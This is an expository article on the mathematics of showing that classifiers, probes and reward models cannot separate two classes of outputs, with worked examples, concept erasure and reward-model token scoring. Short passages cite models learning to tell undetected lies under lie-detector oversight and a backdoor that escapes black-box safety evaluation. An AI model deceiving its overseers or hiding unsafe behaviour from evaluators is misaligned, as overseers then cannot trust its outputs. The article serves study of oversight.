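# Showing that a classifier or reward model cannot separate two classes of outputs

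## What it means to say two classes cannot be separated

A classifier sorts items into classes. In AI research, the items are often outputs, like answers, status reports or essays, and there are often two classes, such as honest and misleading answers, or essays written by people and essays written by machines. Researchers regularly claim that a particular classifier or a human judge cannot separate two such classes, or that nothing can. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence that settles one may not settle another.

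A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human preferences. It takes in a prompt and a reply and returns one number, which developers use to train another model towards replies that score high. Equal average scores for honest and misleading answers would not show that a reward model cannot tell them apart. For example, a thousand honest answers might all score 0, while half of a thousand misleading ones score −1 and the other half +1. Both groups average 0, yet anyone who looks at the scores can sort all two thousand answers without a mistake.

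### Scores, thresholds and rankings

A scorer is anything that gives an output a number or a verdict, such as a classifier, a reward model or a human evaluator. A threshold turns numbers into verdicts by putting outputs that score above it in one class and the rest in the other. If the aim is to catch misleading answers, the true positive rate is the share of misleading answers that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

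Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained linear classifiers to detect lies from a language model's internal activations on a reply. Each detector returns a number, and the researchers set the threshold to catch a chosen share of the lies. At a true positive rate of 90%, the detectors flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies for every model above one billion parameters. But when the researchers trained the detectors on a different collection of lies, they flagged more than 30% of truthful replies for the Qwen family of models at the same true positive rate. Such a rate applies to one trained scorer on one collection of outputs, and it can change a lot when either changes.

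Both rates depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random misleading answer scores above a random honest one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that every misleading answer scores above every honest one, and 0.5 means that the scores rank the two classes no better than chance.

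An AUROC of 0.2 is evidence of separation, because reversing the verdicts gives 0.8. With reward models, the direction of the separation also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured AUROC as how often a lie that the detector had missed outscored an honest reply, so a reward model that ranks every honest reply first gets 0, and a score above 0.5 means the lies tend to rank higher. Their reward models learned from simulated cheap labelers who picked an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The higher a reward model's AUROC, the more undetected lies the finished language model tended to produce, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.94 depending on the model. So in many runs these reward models could separate the two classes, but they tended to rank the lies higher.

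Scores can distinguish two classes perfectly even when the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The imagined reward model with honest answers at 0 and misleading ones at −1 and +1 has an AUROC of 0.5, because a misleading answer outscores an honest one half the time. Ranking answers by score is therefore useless for separating the classes, but checking whether the score is 0 identifies every honest answer.

### A worked example with four possible outputs

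How well any scorer could do depends on the outputs themselves. Suppose a coding assistant ends each job with one of four stock reports, and that an honest assistant and a misleading one file them with these probabilities:

| Report | Honest | Misleading | Misleading ÷ honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Some tests fail | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Tests still running | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
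| No tests were needed | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The same sentence can be true after one job and false after another, which is why all four reports occur in both columns.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, where an event is any set of reports. Here the set with the largest difference contains "All tests pass" and "No tests were needed". The misleading assistant files one of those two with probability 0.65 and the honest one with probability 0.30, so TV is 0.35. TV also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the four rows, which is (0.30 + 0.35 + 0 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.35. A TV of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means that the assistants never file the same report.

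The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio. We can classify a report as misleading if its ratio is above 1 and honest if it is below 1. ("Tests still running" has a ratio of exactly 1, so either label does equally well.) This rule catches 65% of misleading reports and wrongly flags 30% of honest ones. If the two classes are equally common, it is right (0.65 + 0.70) / 2 = 67.5% of the time.

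No scorer can beat that, and *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a short row-by-row proof. Any scorer must call "All tests pass" either misleading or honest. Calling it misleading is correct for the 0.50 in the misleading column, and calling it honest is correct for the 0.20 in the honest column. The best choice in each row is therefore the larger number, and flipping a coin between the verdicts only averages the two. The larger numbers add up to 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.35. Each class supplies half of the reports, so the best accuracy is half of this sum, 0.675. In general, the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, so the sum is 1 + TV and the best achievable accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. Nielsen (2014) derives the matching formula for the lowest possible error, (1 − TV)/2, in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff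 upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*. He also cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that a likelihood-ratio test misses the fewest cases for any given false positive rate.

The formula applies only when the two classes are the same size. If only one report in ten is misleading, a report needs a ratio above 9 to be more likely misleading than honest, and the highest ratio in the table is 2.5. The best rule then calls every report honest and is right 90% of the time. TV is still 0.35, so an accuracy figure is nearly meaningless without the class sizes.

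The two classes can also become easier to separate when the scorer gets several outputs at once. With two independent reports from the same assistant, the TV between the possible pairs is about 0.54, and the best accuracy rises from 67.5% to about 77%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that if the TV for a single output is d, the TV for m independent outputs is at most 1 − (1 − d)^m. For ten reports this ceiling is about 0.99, so overlap between single reports does not guarantee overlap between long records.

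TV limits the AUROC as well. Used as a score, the likelihood ratio in the table has an AUROC of about 0.74, below the general ceiling of about 0.79 that follows from a theorem by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*

Nobody has such tables for real language, but a scorer's results still give a lower bound on TV. At any threshold, TV is at least the sum of the shares of each class that the scorer gets right, minus 1. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) builds estimates from this fact. If a scorer gets 90% of each class right, TV is at least 0.8. If it gets 50% of each right, the bound is 0, which is true of any two classes. The classes may overlap, the scorer may be poor, or the threshold may be in the wrong place. The same paper gives an example in which a threshold of one half misses a difference that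 a better threshold would catch.

### Four claims of rising strength

For a scorer that returns a yes or a no, the advantage is the gap between its true positive rate and its false positive rate, ignoring the sign. Ignoring the sign takes care of scorers that point the wrong way. A scorer fails, in the sense used below, if its advantage is at most some small number ε fixed beforehand. One can then claim any of the following:

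1. This scorer fails.
2. Every scorer of a given class fails, for instance every linear classifier.
3. Every efficient scorer fails, meaning every one that runs in a feasible amount of time.
4. Every possible scorer fails, however much computation it uses.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) uses one definition for claims about efficient scorers and claims about all possible scorers. Two distributions are (s, ε)-indistinguishable if every Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) of size at most s has an advantage of at most ε. With no limit on s, this is the same as a TV of at most ε. If the limit on s grows moderately with the length of the outputs, the definition covers only efficient scorers. Cryptographers call two distributions computationally indistinguishable when no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart.

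If no scorer in a set can separate the two classes, no scorer in any subset can either. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) makes this point for statistical distance, another name for TV, which caps the advantage of algorithms with unlimited computing power and therefore of efficient ones too. Linear classifiers are quick to compute, so a proof about every efficient scorer covers them. But even a proof about every possible scorer covers only scorers that work from the same outputs. It doesn't cover a colleague who reruns the tests, because they have information that isn't in the report.

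No claim on the list implies the one above it, and the four reports are enough to show this for most of the steps. A scorer that flags only "Tests still running" flags 30% of honest reports and 30% of misleading ones, so its advantage is 0. This doesn't show that every scorer that flags a single report has an advantage of 0, since one that flags only "All tests pass" has an advantage of 0.30.

Any scorer whose only input is whether the tests are still running has an advantage of 0, even with unlimited computing power, because the answer is yes for 30% of reports in both classes. A four-row lookup table outside this group of scorers reaches the maximum advantage of 0.35 with very little computation. An efficient scorer can therefore succeed even when every scorer in a particular group fails.

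The difference between efficient scorers and all possible scorers matters only for longer outputs. Two bits are enough to encode the four reports, and a tiny circuit can compute any rule on two bits, so any scorer of the reports can be made efficient. A pseudorandom generator is a better example. It stretches a short random seed into a longer string that efficient algorithms cannot tell from a truly random one. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the string has 256, and that one class consists of the generator's strings and the other of truly random ones. A scorer that tried every seed and flagged any string that some seed produces would flag all of the generator's strings. It would flag a truly random string with probability at most 2^(128−256), or 2^−128, by a calculation that *Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions* gives for any seed and string length. TV is therefore almost exactly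 1, but the search may take 2^128 attempts, more than any computer could finish. If the generator is sound, no efficient scorer can separate the two classes, even though they barely overlap.

*Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* states that efficiently producible distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Cryptographers rely on these functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, but nobody has proved that any exist. A claim that no efficient scorer can separate two classes therefore usually rests on an unproven assumption, unless TV is so small that the claim holds for all scorers, efficient or not.

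Srivastava applies this kind of argument to safety testing. He assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which are easy to invert with a secret key. A deployment environment that has the key can then trigger a model's unsafe behaviour every time, while an efficient evaluator without the key has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing the model from a safe one. The theorem does not cover an evaluator who obtains the key.

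### What a single collision proves

So far, failure has meant an advantage close to zero. People also use the word for something much milder, a scorer that makes at least one mistake. A single collision, which is a pair of outputs from different classes that receive the same score, is enough to show this. A threshold, or any other rule that uses only the score, must put both outputs in the same class and so misclassifies one of them, which means the scorer cannot separate the classes perfectly.

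A collision, where an output from one class gets the same score as an output from the other, refutes only the claim that the scorer separates the classes perfectly. Suppose there are fifty honest and fifty misleading answers, all equally likely. Every misleading answer scores above every honest one, except that the lowest misleading answer ties with the highest honest one. The best threshold classifies 99 of the 100 answers correctly. Of the 2,500 possible pairs, 2,499 are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.9998. It would be false, in any ordinary sense of the words, to conclude from this collision that the scorer "cannot distinguish honest from misleading answers". How much a collision matters depends on how often the colliding outputs occur, which can't be determined from the collision alone.

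Whether a collision affects other scorers depends on its cause. If two different texts happen to receive the same score, another scorer may well score them differently. If the same text occurs in both classes, as "All tests pass" does in the table, every scorer that uses only the text has the same collision, so none can separate the classes perfectly. A scorer can still be highly accurate if the shared text is rare, or if it is much more common in one class than in the other.

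A threshold can fail to separate the classes even when no honest answer has the same score as a misleading one. For example, if honest answers score −1 or +1 and misleading ones score 0, every threshold misclassifies some answers.

### Ways to establish such a claim

A counterexample gives specific outputs that a scorer, or every scorer in some class, must get wrong. An exhaustive-case argument divides all possible inputs into finitely many cases and checks each one. A bound limits performance using a property of the two distributions, as (1 + TV)/2 does for accuracy. A reduction shows that any efficient scorer that succeeds could be used to break a cryptographic assumption, so no such scorer exists if the assumption holds. A statistical test compares samples from the two classes without requiring knowledge of their distributions, but failing to find a significant difference does not prove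 that there is none.

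## Linear classifiers and the exclusive-or problem

A linear classifier multiplies each number describing an output by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It puts the output in one class if the total is above 0 and in the other if it isn't. Researchers call a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal activations a linear probe, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one to detect lies. Linear classifiers are simple enough that one can prove none of them can separate certain classes, and the standard example needs only four points.

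Suppose that two numbers describe a coding assistant's report. The first, x1, is 1 if the report says that the tests pass and 0 if it says that they fail. The second, x2, is 1 if the tests really pass and 0 if they really fail. A report is misleading when the two numbers differ:

| x1 (report says "pass") | x2 (tests pass) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Honest |
| 1 | 0 | Misleading |
| 0 | 1 | Misleading |
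| 1 | 1 | Honest |

Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR): one or the other, and not both.

### Why no line separates the four points

Suppose that some weights w1 and w2 and some constant b make the score w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b positive for misleading reports only. The four rows of the table then give four conditions:

1. b ≤ 0
2. w1 + b > 0
3. w2 + b > 0
4. w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the first and last inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the middle two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist. If honest reports get the positive scores instead, every inequality reverses and the two sums still contradict each other.

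Geometry also shows that no line can separate the two classes. The point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the two honest points and also between the two misleading ones. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the score at (0.5, 0.5) would have to be both at most 0 and above 0, which is impossible. More generally, the convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A point in the convex hulls of both classes, as (0.5, 0.5) is here, is a certificate of inseparability because it rules out every separating line and is quick to check.

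Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the problem famous in *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about a type of early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the 1950s. Their perceptrons add up the weighted outputs of many units, each of which may receive only some of the inputs. Minsky and Papert proved that such a perceptron can decide whether the number of active inputs is odd only if at least one unit receives all the inputs. Exclusive-or is this task with two inputs.

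Their proof averages the votes over every reordering of the inputs. Reordering doesn't change whether the number of active inputs is odd, so the averaged total still gives the right answer, and it depends only on how many inputs are active. If each unit depends on at most k inputs, the averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of active inputs. But it has to change sign each time that number goes up by one, from 0 to n, and only a polynomial of degree at least n can change sign n times.

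With two inputs, a single unit that sees both is enough. If the product x1·x2 is available as a third feature, the score x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 0 for both honest reports and 1 for both misleading ones, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. A small neural network can manage without the product. One unit computes x1 − x2, another computes x2 − x1, each replaces a negative result with 0, and their sum is 1 for misleading reports and 0 for honest ones. (Proofs about such networks have to treat separately the cases in which each unit is on or off.)

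The impossibility proof covers only linear classifiers of x1 and x2. In 1971 Minsky and Papert went further than their proofs and told funders they believed networks with a hidden layer could do little more than a simple perceptron. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues claimed to have overcome these problems with multilayer networks and called the pessimism misplaced.

A linear score can separate the two classes if the final step isn't a threshold, since x1 − x2 is 0 for all the honest reports and no others.

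### Certificates for larger sets of points

A computer can add up inequalities in the same way for thousands of outputs with hundreds of features each. Suppose d numbers describe each output. The task is to find weights and a constant that give every misleading point a score of at least 1 and every honest point a score of at most −1. With finitely many points, shifting and rescaling any separating boundary produces this gap. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, either finds such weights or finds a non-negative multiplier for each inequality such that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that one or the other exists.

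For exclusive-or, all four multipliers are 1. In general, the classifier's weights and constant must both cancel out of the sum. The constant cancels only if the multipliers for the two classes have the same total, and the weights cancel only if the multiplied points in each class have the same sum. Dividing both sums by the common total gives an average of the misleading points and an average of the honest points, and these averages are equal. Their shared value lies in both convex hulls, so the algebraic contradiction and the shared point are the same certificate.

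If two finite classes of points in d dimensions are not linearly separable, some d + 2 or fewer of those points are enough to certify it. This follows from Paul Kirchberger's 1902 theorem, which *Kirchberger's Theorem for Complexes of Oriented Matroids* (Hochstättler, Keip and Knauer, 2021) explains with black and white sheep in a meadow. If a straight fence can separate the colours within every group of four sheep, then one straight fence can separate the whole flock by colour. The groups have four members because the meadow is two-dimensional, and in d dimensions they have d + 2.

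The certificate needs at most d + 2 points because its multipliers have to satisfy d + 2 linear equations, one for each of the d coordinates, one for the constant, and one that fixes their total. If these equations have a non-negative solution, they have one with at most d + 2 non-zero entries, and points whose multiplier is 0 can be left out. Fewer points are not enough in general. In the plane, apart from special cases such as three points on a line, the four points form either two crossing segments, as in exclusive-or, or a triangle of one class around a point of the other.

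*How Hard is it to be a Star?* (2025) adds two qualifications. First, the number d + 2 applies to strict separation, in which no point may lie on the boundary. If points may lie on it, the groups need 2d + 2 members. Second, the quick certificate search is for finite lists of outputs. The paper also considers classes that are whole regions of space, described by polynomial inequalities. Kirchberger's theorem still applies to such regions if they are closed and bounded, but there are infinitely many groups to check. Deciding whether a plane strictly separates the regions is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial condition holds for all real numbers.

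### Why small samples are always separable

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. A labelling puts each point in one of two classes, so N points have 2^N labellings. Suppose that the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, and in d dimensions that no d + 1 lie in a common hyperplane. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The number of separable labellings is then

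2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)].

A linear classifier can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings of the four corners of a square. The other two are exclusive-or and its reverse.

The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with either label if some separating boundary can pass through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through a fixed point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that allow both labels is the count for the old points in one dimension fewer. With three corners of the square, all 8 labellings are separable, and 6 of them allow a separating line through the fourth corner, so the four corners have 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings.

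If N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, so every labelling is separable. This also explains why the product feature solves exclusive-or. It maps the four corners to four points in general position in three dimensions, where a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling.

This matters for probes because activations have so many dimensions. Suppose a model's activation on each reply consists of 4,096 numbers, and researchers have labelled 1,000 replies as honest or misleading. If the activations are in general position, some linear probe would separate the two classes perfectly even if the researchers had assigned the labels by flipping coins. The same is true for any sample of up to 4,097 replies, so a sample of that size can never show that the classes are inseparable. Even with 8,194 replies, exactly half of all possible labellings are separable. Perfect accuracy on the training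 sample is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real difference between the classes, and researchers have to test it on new replies.

Real activations may not be in general position, and then a smaller sample can be inseparable. In the extreme case, the same activation occurs once in each class, and those two points are inseparable. If all the activations lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, 52 points can be enough.

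Like a single collision, a certificate rules out only perfect separation, and only by linear classifiers. In the exclusive-or example, the score x1 − x2 − 0.5 misclassifies only the reports that say the tests fail when they pass. It is right 75% of the time if the four cases are equally common, and 99.9% of the time if one report in a thousand is of that kind.

### Equal averages and the LEACE theorem

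Researchers who work on concept erasure edit a model's activations so that a concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes, can no longer be recovered from them. This is a much stronger goal than making a classifier err occasionally. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves exactly when erasure succeeds against linear predictors, under a particular definition of success.

Belrose and colleagues proved a theorem about convex loss functions. A loss function gives a penalty for each combination of a prediction and a true class, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is the logistic loss commonly used to train probes. A constant predictor ignores the activation and always returns the same output. They showed that the classes have the same average activation if and only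 if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, a condition they call linear guardedness.

If two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant predictor. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss from always returning its average prediction for that class. That average equals its prediction at the class's average activation, because the predictor is linear. The two classes therefore share the same average prediction, and always returning it does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the average activations differ, some linear predictor has a lower logistic loss than the best constant predictor. At the best constant predictor, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference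 between the average activations, so a small change to the weights in the right direction lowers the loss.

Exclusive-or satisfies the theorem's condition, since both classes average (0.5, 0.5). Yet the score x1 − x2 − 0.5 classifies three of the four reports correctly, while a constant predictor gets only two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to convex losses. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however large, and a loss that does this isn't convex. Squared error is convex, and by that measure the score does worse than a constant. If the target is +1 for misleading reports and −1 for honest ones, the score gives −0.5 to both honest reports, and 0.5 and −1.5 to the misleading ones. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 6.25, with an average of 1.75, while a predictor that always returns 0 has an average of 1. The increase in error on the one misclassified report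 outweighs the reduction on the other three.

A probe trained to minimize loss can be far less accurate than the best threshold on the same feature. Suppose a feature is 0 for every honest answer, +1 for 99% of misleading answers, and −99 for the other 1%. Both classes average 0. A threshold of 0.5 catches 99% of misleading answers without flagging any honest ones, and the AUROC is 0.99. But if the classes are the same size, a probe trained to the optimum with logistic loss gives this feature a weight of 0, because each answer at −99 cancels 99 answers at +1.

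AUROC is therefore no safer than accuracy here, although every linear score happens to have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for exclusive-or with equally common cases. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear score can rank the classes well even when their averages are equal. They also note that an optimally trained logistic probe returns a constant on the data used to fit the eraser, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5 by construction. This result is not evidence about new data, where the averages may differ again.

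Belrose and colleagues list several conditions equivalent to equal averages, including that every linear classifier "exhibits statistical parity". The paper's appendix defines parity as an equal average of the predictor's real-valued output, before any threshold. This condition holds on exclusive-or, where the average output is −0.5 in both classes. In work on fairness, statistical parity usually means that a classifier gives the same share of positive verdicts in each group. The equivalence would be false under that definition, because the threshold rule on exclusive-or flags half of the misleading reports and none of the honest ones. The abstract's claim that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is also true only of average outputs before any threshold.

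The method equalises the averages with the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that a linear map plus a constant shift can make. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. In a test on short biographies, logistic probes could predict gender no better than chance after the edit, while their accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models. This raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so linearly available information matters to these networks even though they aren't linear.

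### What survives linear erasure

LEACE would leave the four exclusive-or points unchanged because the two classes already have the same average. But among reports that say "pass", a linear rule using only x2 can separate the honest ones from the misleading ones.

He and colleagues study this problem for shared medical data, where a hospital wants recipients to predict something, such as a diagnosis, without learning a sensitive attribute. They prove that if the diagnosis and the attribute are correlated, an eraser cannot make the attribute groups' averages equal both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying all linear information about the diagnosis. If the groups have equal averages within each diagnosis, then each group's overall average is a mixture of the same two diagnosis averages, in proportions that differ between the groups. These mixtures can be equal only if the two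 diagnosis averages are equal, which leaves a linear predictor with no information about the diagnosis.

In experiments on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, the sensitive attribute remained detectable within task classes after LEACE for all four vision models. Another experiment used chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. An attack on all the erased data together did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which an auditor could easily mistake for successful erasure. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also finds that low linear leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within each task class.

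Blocking nonlinear classifiers as well requires the edited activations to be statistically independent of the concept. Their distribution is then the same in every class, so no scorer can do better than chance. For activations with finitely many possible values, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much other information can remain, which is the information the original activation still carries once the concept is known. With four equally likely exclusive-or points, the activation carries 2 bits, and whether the report is misleading accounts for 1 of them, so at most 1 bit can survive. Keeping x1 and deleting x2 reaches this bound, since half of the reports that say "pass" and half of those that say "fail" are misleading. For other distributions, according to the paper, the bound may not be achievable.

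Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a network to remove a concept from an activation and keep everything else. An encoder produces the edited activation, and a decoder reconstructs the original from that and the concept. The training penalises reconstruction errors and any measured dependence between the edited activation and the concept. They prove that the edit achieves this goal if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero. On the exclusive-or points, an encoder that returns x1 meets both conditions, because x1 is independent of the class and the decoder can compute x2 from x1 and the class.

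Independence alone ensures that no scorer can separate the two classes, and the rebuilding condition ensures that the edit removes nothing else. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept before the edit. It also assumes a network that meets both conditions perfectly, and Simai and colleagues say that training on finite data may not produce one. They therefore evaluate the trained networks empirically, by testing held-out data for dependence and using nonlinear probes to try to recover the concept.

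Other recent methods also rely on such probes. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match the distributions of the classes and keep only a chosen number of dimensions. In some configurations nonlinear probes fell to near-chance accuracy, and the concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remained. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase the concept gradually and measure how much useful information is lost as they do so. They found a better trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping useful information on activations from more capable models, which keep different concepts further apart.

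If one probe fails, a different one may still succeed, because the failure is evidence about that probe and its training. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear adversary from recovering a concept, without badly damaging the activations, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suggest that, in the worst case, a network's activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, which would hide it from every efficient scorer if the encryption is sound.

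## Scoring every one-token reply with a reward model

With one fixed scorer and a finite set of outputs, a computer can score every output to find out how the scorer ranks them. Researchers have done this with reward models for one-token replies, the shortest a language model can give. A token is a word, piece of a word, punctuation mark or other short string from a fixed vocabulary, so there are as many one-token replies as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

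### How a reward model learns its scores

To make a reward model, developers usually start from a trained language model and change its final step to output a score. They then train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which people have marked the one they prefer. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the formula gives the probability that people prefer A as

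1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the reply people chose. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt would not change the loss, so training does not set a zero point, and a threshold that works for one prompt may fail for another. A reward model can rank the replies to every prompt perfectly and still have a poor AUROC on replies pooled from many prompts, so it is safer to compare replies to a single prompt.

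### Ten reward models and one question

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score one-token replies to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion. Four came from Google's Gemma 2 family and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. Most of these are not sensible answers, since the vocabularies include fragments of code, emoji and blank space.

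The models' scores differed a good deal. For example, one developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma model scored variants of "love" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to pieces of programming code.

Christian and colleagues measured the disagreement on a common set of answers, about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors choose which of two they rank higher. Their measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's visitors. Excluding ties, two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs, and a reward model and the visitors agreed on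 about 65%. The visitors saw pictures and are not a representative sample of people, so the 65% is at best a rough estimate of how often a reward model agrees with human preferences.

The wording of the prompt affected whether scores varied more with sentiment among positive words or among negative ones. Words were rated from very negative to very positive using a published list, and the slope was how steeply the reward rose or fell with that rating. When the prompt asked for the "greatest" thing, the slope was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models, and in nine when it asked for the "best". When it asked for the "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the models. Many tokens scored low for both "best" and "worst", and a few noncommittal answers, such as "depends", scored high for both, so the scores for one prompt were not simply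 the reverse of the scores for the other.

More common words tended to score higher. The association was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This could be partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the association was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". So the evidence that frequency itself raises the score is good for "worst" but weak for "best".

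Some words for groups of people scored extremely low. In one Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token. On the website's list, visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the average rank across the reward models was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately often in the harmful replies that people reject, so training lowers the score of any reply that mentions them. Consistent with this, a search for the lowest-scoring short replies found "Jews" both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. The explanation is hard to check because the developers documented their training data poorly.

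### What a complete table settles

Anyone with the full table can label two groups of tokens and compute exactly how well a model's scores separate them. For example, the same Llama model's 22 highest-scoring tokens include five forms of "love", with scores of 3.250, 2.672, 2.672, 2.281 and 2.281, and two forms of "opportunity", with scores of 2.641 and 2.406. The forms differ in capitalization or a leading space. "Love" scores higher in six of the ten pairs with one token from each group, so the AUROC is 0.6. There is no sampling error, because the calculation covers every pair. The same calculation works for groups of thousands of tokens.

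The AUROC of 0.6 weights each listed token equally. If people only wrote "love" in lower case, the AUROC for their replies would be 0, because both forms of "opportunity" score higher. A table of scores doesn't show how often people give each reply, and most of the 128,000 tokens would almost never occur as answers. People also chose the labels, and the table can't be used to check those choices.

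Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, applied this kind of labelling to 54 versions of the prompt. Their labels came from a psychologists' dictionary of words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". For the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and the Gemma models ranked the relationship words higher. The negative prompts reversed both differences. They found the same pattern in the original language models, before any preference training.

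They also trained their own reward models from one small Gemma and one small Llama model, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more in their experiments. Two reward models trained on the same preferences can therefore separate the same two groups of words differently, so an exact result for one does not carry over to the other.

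### Why ties are cheap

A score stored in 16 bits can take at most 2^16 = 65,536 values. If a model scores 128,000 tokens, some of them must tie, by the pigeonhole principle. Even if 65,535 tokens each had a different score, the remaining 62,465 would have to share the last value.

Christian and colleagues do not state the precision of their scores, but they appear to have used bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Its values are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, and 1/16 apart between 8 and 16. For the two models whose scores appear in the main text, every printed one-token score matches one of these values after decimal rounding. The Llama model's list of lowest scores also contains ties, with seven code fragments sharing −10.75 and the word "homosexual" having the same printed score as the code fragment "(struct".

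Ties are far more common than the limit of 65,536 suggests, because most of the possible values are far from the scores that occur. The Llama model's lowest score is about −11.44, and there are only 184 bfloat16 values from there up to −4. Its scores have a mean of −6.78 and a variance of 2.60 over the roughly 85,000 tokens that the two vocabularies share. For a distribution of any shape with this mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality limits how much can be far above the mean, so at least 74% of the tokens score below −4. If all the scores are in bfloat16, over 60,000 tokens share those 184 values, an average of more than 300 tokens per value.

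None of this shows that the model separates any two classes badly, because the pigeonhole principle guarantees only that some tokens tie, not that tokens from different classes do. A scorer that returns only 0 or 1 has many more ties than a reward model and could still separate two classes perfectly. A tie between tokens from different classes is a collision, but it may result from rounding and disappear with a 32-bit score.

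### From one token to ten

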